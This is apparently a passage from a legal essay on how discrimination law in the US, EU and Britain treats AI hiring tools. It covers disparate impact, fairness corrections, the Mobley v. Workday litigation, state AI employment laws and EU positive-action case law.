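Banks and colleagues fear that disparate impact law is collapsing just when AI makes it most necessary. They argue that no other part of discrimination law covers most of the gaps between groups that AI will produce. A model has no intentions, and its complexity makes it hard to infer what its developers intended. The Supreme Court also does not usually treat a proxy for race as a racial classification. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), for example, a prosecutor removed Spanish-speaking jurors who seemed unlikely to rely on the official interpreter. The Court held that this reason was race-neutral, although applying it could exclude many Latino jurors.

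An employer may know about a gap without intending it. Suppose the insurance company learns that its model selects fewer women, but keeps the model because it predicts well. In constitutional cases, the Court has found a discriminatory purpose only when a decision-maker acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. By that standard the company has no discriminatory purpose, so the women it rejects would have to sue under disparate impact law.

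Banks and colleagues also argue that AI reverses the relationship between accuracy and equality. In the 1960s, employers used crude requirements that misjudged people and kept Black workers out, so removing them improved accuracy and narrowed gaps. A sophisticated model may instead detect the effects of poor schools or inherited poverty on later performance, so making its scores more accurate may widen the gap between groups. In the economists' model, this happens when the difference in quality between groups is real and the employer had been ignoring group membership, but under other conditions better information narrows the gap.

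Where the gap is real, even traditional disparate impact law gives limited help. An employer with an accurate and job-related model meets the second step. The applicant can then win only by finding an alternative that works as well with less impact, and the more accurate the model, the fewer such alternatives exist. Banks and colleagues recognise this and want a stronger law that weighs accuracy against several kinds of gap, such as differences in selection rates and errors. That would go well beyond *Griggs*, which struck down requirements because they did not predict performance. Someone could defend *Griggs* against the administration and still reject this stronger law.

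Another difficulty with protecting a fixed list of groups is that AI models can sort people by combinations of many features, including trivial ones such as their web browser, and consistently reject a set of people who have no common race, sex or age. Title VII gives those people no claim. Banks and colleagues leave open when, if ever, the law should protect them. If the law treated every group that a model creates like a race, almost any selection would be suspect, because ranking applicants always puts some of them at the bottom.

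### Whether correcting an algorithm is discrimination

An employer that finds an unjustified gap may break the law by ignoring it or by correcting it in the wrong way. Banks and colleagues describe an employer whose model selects white applicants at a substantially higher rate than Black applicants. To narrow the gap, the employer retrains the model on reweighted data or adopts a less accurate one. They think a court could treat either step as discrimination under *Ricci*.

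Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang reached a similar conclusion in *Affirmative Algorithms: The Legal Grounds for Fairness as Awareness* (2020). They argued that modern discrimination law would probably treat most methods of making algorithms fair as affirmative action, which needs a strong justification. They looked for one in government-contracting cases, which let a city favour minority-owned firms only to the extent that it can document specific past discrimination. For hiring, this approach would require an employer to measure how much of a gap between groups comes from discrimination and correct no more than that. Suppose blind grading showed that supervisors had underrated 15 of the insurance company's 50 capable women. The company would have grounds to correct that error, but not to close the rest of the gap without evidence that discrimination caused it.

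Pauline Kim replied in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a court should ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone before asking whether it is justified affirmative action. Building a model involves many choices, and a developer can consider race in some of them without treating any applicant differently because of race. If speech recognition software garbles the answers of people with a particular accent, for example, a developer may have to compare groups to notice the fault. Repairing it takes away nothing that other applicants had a right to, and no one is entitled to the first model a company builds.

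Jason Bent took a third position in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), concluding that the law left some room for race-aware design even if it counts as affirmative action. The Supreme Court had allowed a private employer in 1979 and a public one in 1987 to adopt limited voluntary plans to open up jobs that few Black workers or women had traditionally held, and it has not overruled those decisions. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that some might think later rulings have fatally undermined them, and concludes that employers may, at most, consider race to remedy specific past discrimination. Relying on Bent's argument is now much riskier for an employer than it was in 2020.

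Kim's distinction seems right for repairs that make a model more accurate, such as fixing a biased target. It also works fairly well for choosing between equally accurate models before anyone applies, because *Ricci* allows employers to consider fairness at the design stage. The third step of a disparate impact case supports this too, since Title VII can hold an employer liable for refusing an equally good practice with less disparate impact. If adopting that practice because of its smaller impact were itself discrimination, an employer could be liable whether it adopted the practice or refused it.

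The distinction is weaker when a developer knowingly gives up accuracy to change the balance between groups. Under the penalty used in the HireVue study, applicants with identical files got identical scores, but the penalty was meant to reduce differences between groups, and it lowered some applicants' rankings. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It cites, among other things, Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a selective school's admissions policy. The Court has not adopted that view, but employers can't safely assume that it never will.

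### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known case on AI hiring software will test some of these rules. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and process job applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). One feature of the software, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools use assessments from pymetrics, the company whose games Bommasani and colleagues studied.

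Workday argued that it was not responsible because its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If the allegations were true, Workday's software took part in deciding whom to reject rather than only applying employers' criteria mechanically. The EEOC had backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

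In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over could choose to join. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its tools differently. Lin answered that the central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, has the same answer for all of them. The standard at that stage was low, and the order mainly let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. It was not a finding that Workday had discriminated.

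In June 2026, Lin ruled that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand them over (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that later that month she refused to dismiss claims under California law and let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability or illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That would not rule out the use of proxies if career gaps count as job qualifications.

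Lin has also ruled that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. In July she refused to let Workday appeal against this ruling before the rest of the case is finished. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't bring such claims. The age statute also gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does, since they can win by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, so even a judge persuaded by the opinion would have little reason to apply it to this claim.

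On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes this motion and a second filing, which opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says these classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people in the collective. It also says applicants described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a challenged feature as from 112 that had.

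If Workday is right about that comparison, a long run of rejections is weaker evidence of a biased algorithm. But the comparison rests on applicants' own accounts, and an AI tool could lower older applicants' chances without changing the kind of reply they receive. Measuring that effect would require selection rates by age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The plaintiffs therefore lack the most direct evidence for the first step of their case, and privilege prevents them from using the company's own tests instead.

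Lin has not ruled on these arguments. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and Dayton's BIN 1340, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), also gives March for the class-action hearing. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually. Each would still need evidence comparing older and younger applicants, because one person's rejections can't show whether a model is biased, and each would have to obtain and pay for it alone.

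## State law in the United States, and European and British law

The Workday plaintiffs lack selection rates by age, and other applicants who suspect a hiring tool of bias usually lack such data too. Of the state and city rules below, only New York City's requires employers to publish selection rates, and it does not cover age. European Union and British law let applicants challenge unequal group results, but strictly limit what an employer may do to even them out.

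### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois law comes closest to judging an AI evaluator by its group results. House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, covers recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. According to LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024), the bill makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class. That wording does not require intent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, the enacted text, defines AI broadly enough to include scoring models and chatbots. The law generally covers employers with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks a year, whereas Title VII covers those with at least 15.

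The clause sets no minimum gap and leaves open whether an employer can defend a gap by showing that its scores predict performance. An employer could argue that "discrimination" means an unjustified gap, as under *Griggs*, and an applicant could reply that the legislature wrote no such defence into the clause. Until courts settle this, a careful employer will compare selection rates and keep evidence of validity. Federal law still forbids employers from closing a gap by adding points for one race.

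The law also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, which restricts how a model may treat an individual even if the group results are balanced. Suppose an insurance company's hiring model uses zip codes to estimate commuting time, because employees with long commutes leave sooner. The company is not interested in applicants' race, but in a segregated city a zip code strongly predicts it. A court would have to decide whether this counts as using a proxy. The ban does not cover hobbies or career gaps, so an applicant who objects to the use of those has to rely on their effect on protected classes.

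Employers must also give notice that they use AI. The state's Department of Human Rights proposed detailed rules in May 2026 but soon withdrew them. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) points out that the statutory duty remains, although it is unclear what counts as proper notice.

Under Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, since 1 October 2026, an employer can't answer a discrimination complaint by blaming an AI tool, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. The law adds no group criterion and doesn't require employers to compare groups, but it gives them a reason to do so. To use its tests as evidence, an employer would presumably have to disclose them, which Workday has avoided doing.

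From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also tell applicants when a tool's output is a substantial factor in a decision. The notice must name the tool and describe the data it uses, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. An employer can withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant that it is doing so and identify the legal basis, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. Ogletree says only the state attorney general can enforce the notice duties. Applicants will learn what the tool analysed about them, but not how it scored other people.

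### New York City's published audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares group results, measuring the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Black women, against the highest rate. Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

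New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on the audit results, although other discrimination laws still apply. In one of the city's invented examples, a "culture fit" tool scores 25% of Asian women above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.33. The law would let the employer publish that ratio and keep using the tool. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the scores predict performance, so a useless tool can get the same audit results as an accurate one.

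When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the overall median. This can miss a gap at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. But if the employer's cut-off selects 10% of the men, only 6.9% of the women pass it, a ratio of 0.69.

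The city also lets auditors combine data from several employers that hire for different jobs, which can hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics. Auditors are not allowed to infer people's race or sex, which the HireVue and Jobindex researchers did, so anyone who does not state it is left out of the ratios. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, so an employer can avoid the audit by giving the tool less influence. If the insurance company gave equal weight to an AI score, a written test and an interview, it would not need an audit.

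The city has also enforced the law weakly. The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The city had relied on complaints, even though applicants who get no notice have little reason to complain. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek fines of up to $1,500 a day for repeated violations.

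The city's rules do not support DLA Piper's description of a right to opt out of the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, if one is available, but employers need not provide one.

### What survives in Colorado

Colorado has replaced its law on both individuals and groups with one about individuals. The original 2024 act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess their tools' impact. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, two months before it was due to start (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May.

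Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer whose AI tool materially influences a hiring decision must:

- tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool;
- within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the decision and the tool's part in it, and explain how to get more information;
- let that person request their personal data and correct factual errors;
- offer human review and reconsideration, as far as this is commercially reasonable;
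- keep records that demonstrate compliance for three years.

Most of these duties are modified versions of protections for individuals in the 2024 act. The new law drops that act's duties to prevent discrimination, manage risk and assess impact, and it doesn't require anyone to test for bias. Vendors must still tell employers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data.

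Suppose the insurance company rejects Maria, the former nurse, partly because its model deducts points for her two-year career gap. If the software recorded the gap as four years, she could have the error corrected. But she couldn't demand a different score, because the right to correction does not cover predictions and scores. A human reviewer would have to consider the evidence rather than simply defer to the tool, and might decide that her gap doesn't matter. The reviewer would not have to ask whether the same penalty had led the company to reject many other capable women.

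The statute does not replace discrimination law with individual review. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination statute, and using a tool is no defence. Courts must divide fault between the employer and the vendor, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But the records employers must keep cover notices, reviews and software versions, so a plaintiff might still have no selection rates to show a court.

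The Colorado law covers more tools than New York City's. A score can materially influence a decision without outweighing every other criterion, so a company that gave it one-third of the weight would probably be covered. The law also applies to university admissions. It takes effect for decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 most employers will have 60 days to correct a violation that can be fixed.

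### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law protects individuals and also examines group results. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. An employer generally can't excuse it by showing that a generalisation is true, although the rules on age are looser. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. The American *Manhart* decision on pensions had reached a similar result.

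Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without objective justification. To justify the rule, the employer must show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. For the insurance company, finding good claims handlers is a legitimate aim, and a penalty for career gaps is appropriate if gaps predict poor work. The penalty is harder to justify as necessary if a model without it would work equally well and select more women. Under Title VII the applicant has to prove that such an alternative exists, whereas in Europe the employer has to justify its practice once the applicant has established a presumption of discrimination.

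EU law also permits positive action, meaning measures to overcome a group's disadvantages. Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, review how the Court of Justice has limited it in hiring and promotion:

| Case | Preference | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Equally qualified women automatically came first | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | Equally qualified women came first unless an individual man had factors in his favour | Lawful |
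| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman could come before a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

In *Kalanke*, the parks department in Bremen, Germany, had to promote a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented. The Court objected that the rule replaced equal opportunity with equal results. In *Marschall*, which concerned a German teacher, the Court accepted that stereotypes often lead employers to prefer a man to an equally qualified woman. An employer could counteract this by preferring women, but only if it assessed each candidate objectively and let individual factors override the preference.

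In *Abrahamsson*, a Swedish university was choosing a professor. When the selection board voted on scientific merit alone, Leif Anderson received five votes and one of the women, Ms Destouni, received three. When the board also considered the goal of appointing more women, Destouni won six votes to two. She withdrew, and the university appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, whom the board had ranked below Anderson. The head of the university thought the difference between them was small enough to permit this, but the Court disagreed. Reserving a limited number of posts for such appointments did not make the preference lawful either.

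The Court is more lenient about measures at earlier stages, which don't decide who gets the job. In *Badeck* (2000), it allowed an employer to reserve training places for women and to guarantee interviews to qualified women where they were under-represented.

### Whether a de-biased model gives an objective assessment

Poe and El Mestari argue that many supposedly fair hiring models break these limits. They focus on models that developers adjust to bring groups' selection rates closer together, the aim of statistical parity. If the groups differ in the share of their applicants who are qualified, and the data represent the groups properly, the adjustment has to undervalue some people's qualifications and overvalue others'. The employer then never makes the objective assessment that *Marschall* requires, because the preference is already in the scores. Poe and El Mestari compare this to a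 quota and conclude that courts would probably find it unlawful.

Their argument clearly applies to separate cut-offs for each group. Hiring from one group first within a band of scores closely resembles the appointment in *Abrahamsson*, because it treats a real difference as too small to matter. By contrast, Poe and El Mestari accept outreach and the measurement of group results, and think it could be lawful to remove even a justified criterion because of its effect on a group.

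The argument is weaker when the records are biased. Correcting the model trained on supervisors' biased ratings, for example, would raise women's selection rate and make the assessment more accurate. Poe and El Mestari acknowledge that a fairness constraint can increase accuracy when the data are unrepresentative, but regard this as happenstance. That description is reasonable if an employer imposes equal rates without investigating, but not if blind grading has shown how much the ratings understate women's work.

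The reach of these cases is also in some doubt, because they all concerned sex and explicit preferences between candidates for public posts. A model trained with a fairness penalty gives identical files identical scores, and the Court has not decided whether using such a model counts as the same kind of preference. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had argued nearly the opposite in 2021. In their view, EU law aims at equality in practice, so criteria such as equalised odds, which take existing differences as given, may themselves need a legal justification.

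### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Its duties concern both individuals and groups, but it doesn't require a particular ratio of selection rates between groups. Vendors must manage risks, document how the system works and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they can't otherwise detect and correct bias.

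An employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

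These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers should therefore check the regulation's current text before relying on either date. A separate ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

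### Breaking ties in Britain

British law also forbids direct and indirect discrimination. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, although the employer could still try to justify the test. An applicant could therefore challenge an AI evaluator without knowing how it produced a group disparity.

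Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 allows, but does not require, an employer to favour someone from a protected group in recruitment or promotion. The employer must reasonably think that the group is under-represented or suffers a disadvantage connected with the protected trait. The person favoured must be as qualified as the other candidate, and favouring them must be a proportionate way to address the problem. The employer must not have a policy of favouring the group. Software that broke every tie in favour of women would look like such a policy, so a manager would have to consider each case.

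AI scores make it harder to define a tie. If one candidate scores 81.3 and another 81.1, running the model again might reverse their order. A manager who has compared both files could reasonably judge the two equally qualified. But an employer can't create ties by setting a low pass mark. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed an interview. The force had then rejected Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, while favouring candidates from under-represented groups. The ruling doesn't bind other tribunals, but it suggests that a wide band of scores would not satisfy section 159.

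Private employers in Britain have no general duty to audit AI evaluators for bias, but public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A public employer that bought an AI evaluator without asking how it worked for different groups would risk the same criticism.

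### Whether accuracy is a full answer to a group gap

Suppose the insurance company's AI evaluator accurately identifies good claims handlers but selects women at 0.75 times the rate of men.

| Place | Does the law look at the gap? | Is accuracy a full answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, as an effect of using AI | Unsettled |
| Connecticut | Yes, under existing discrimination law | Senate Bill 5 leaves this to existing law |
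| New York City | Yes, in the yearly audit | The audit law doesn't ask; the employer must publish the ratio either way |
| Colorado | Not under the new AI law, but existing discrimination law still applies | The AI law doesn't ask; the employer must give notice and offer review either way |
| European Union and Britain | Yes, as possible indirect discrimination | Only if the aim is legitimate and the method is proportionate |

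European and British courts are therefore less willing to accept accuracy as a defence than the Office of Legal Counsel, which asks only for a rational business purpose. If the scores were perfect, the company would have a strong defence, because any other selection would include weaker claims handlers. A court could still question how the company defined a good claims handler. If the definition required people to handle complex claims on their first day, and most women who fell short could learn to do so within a month, the company would struggle to show that the definition was necessary.
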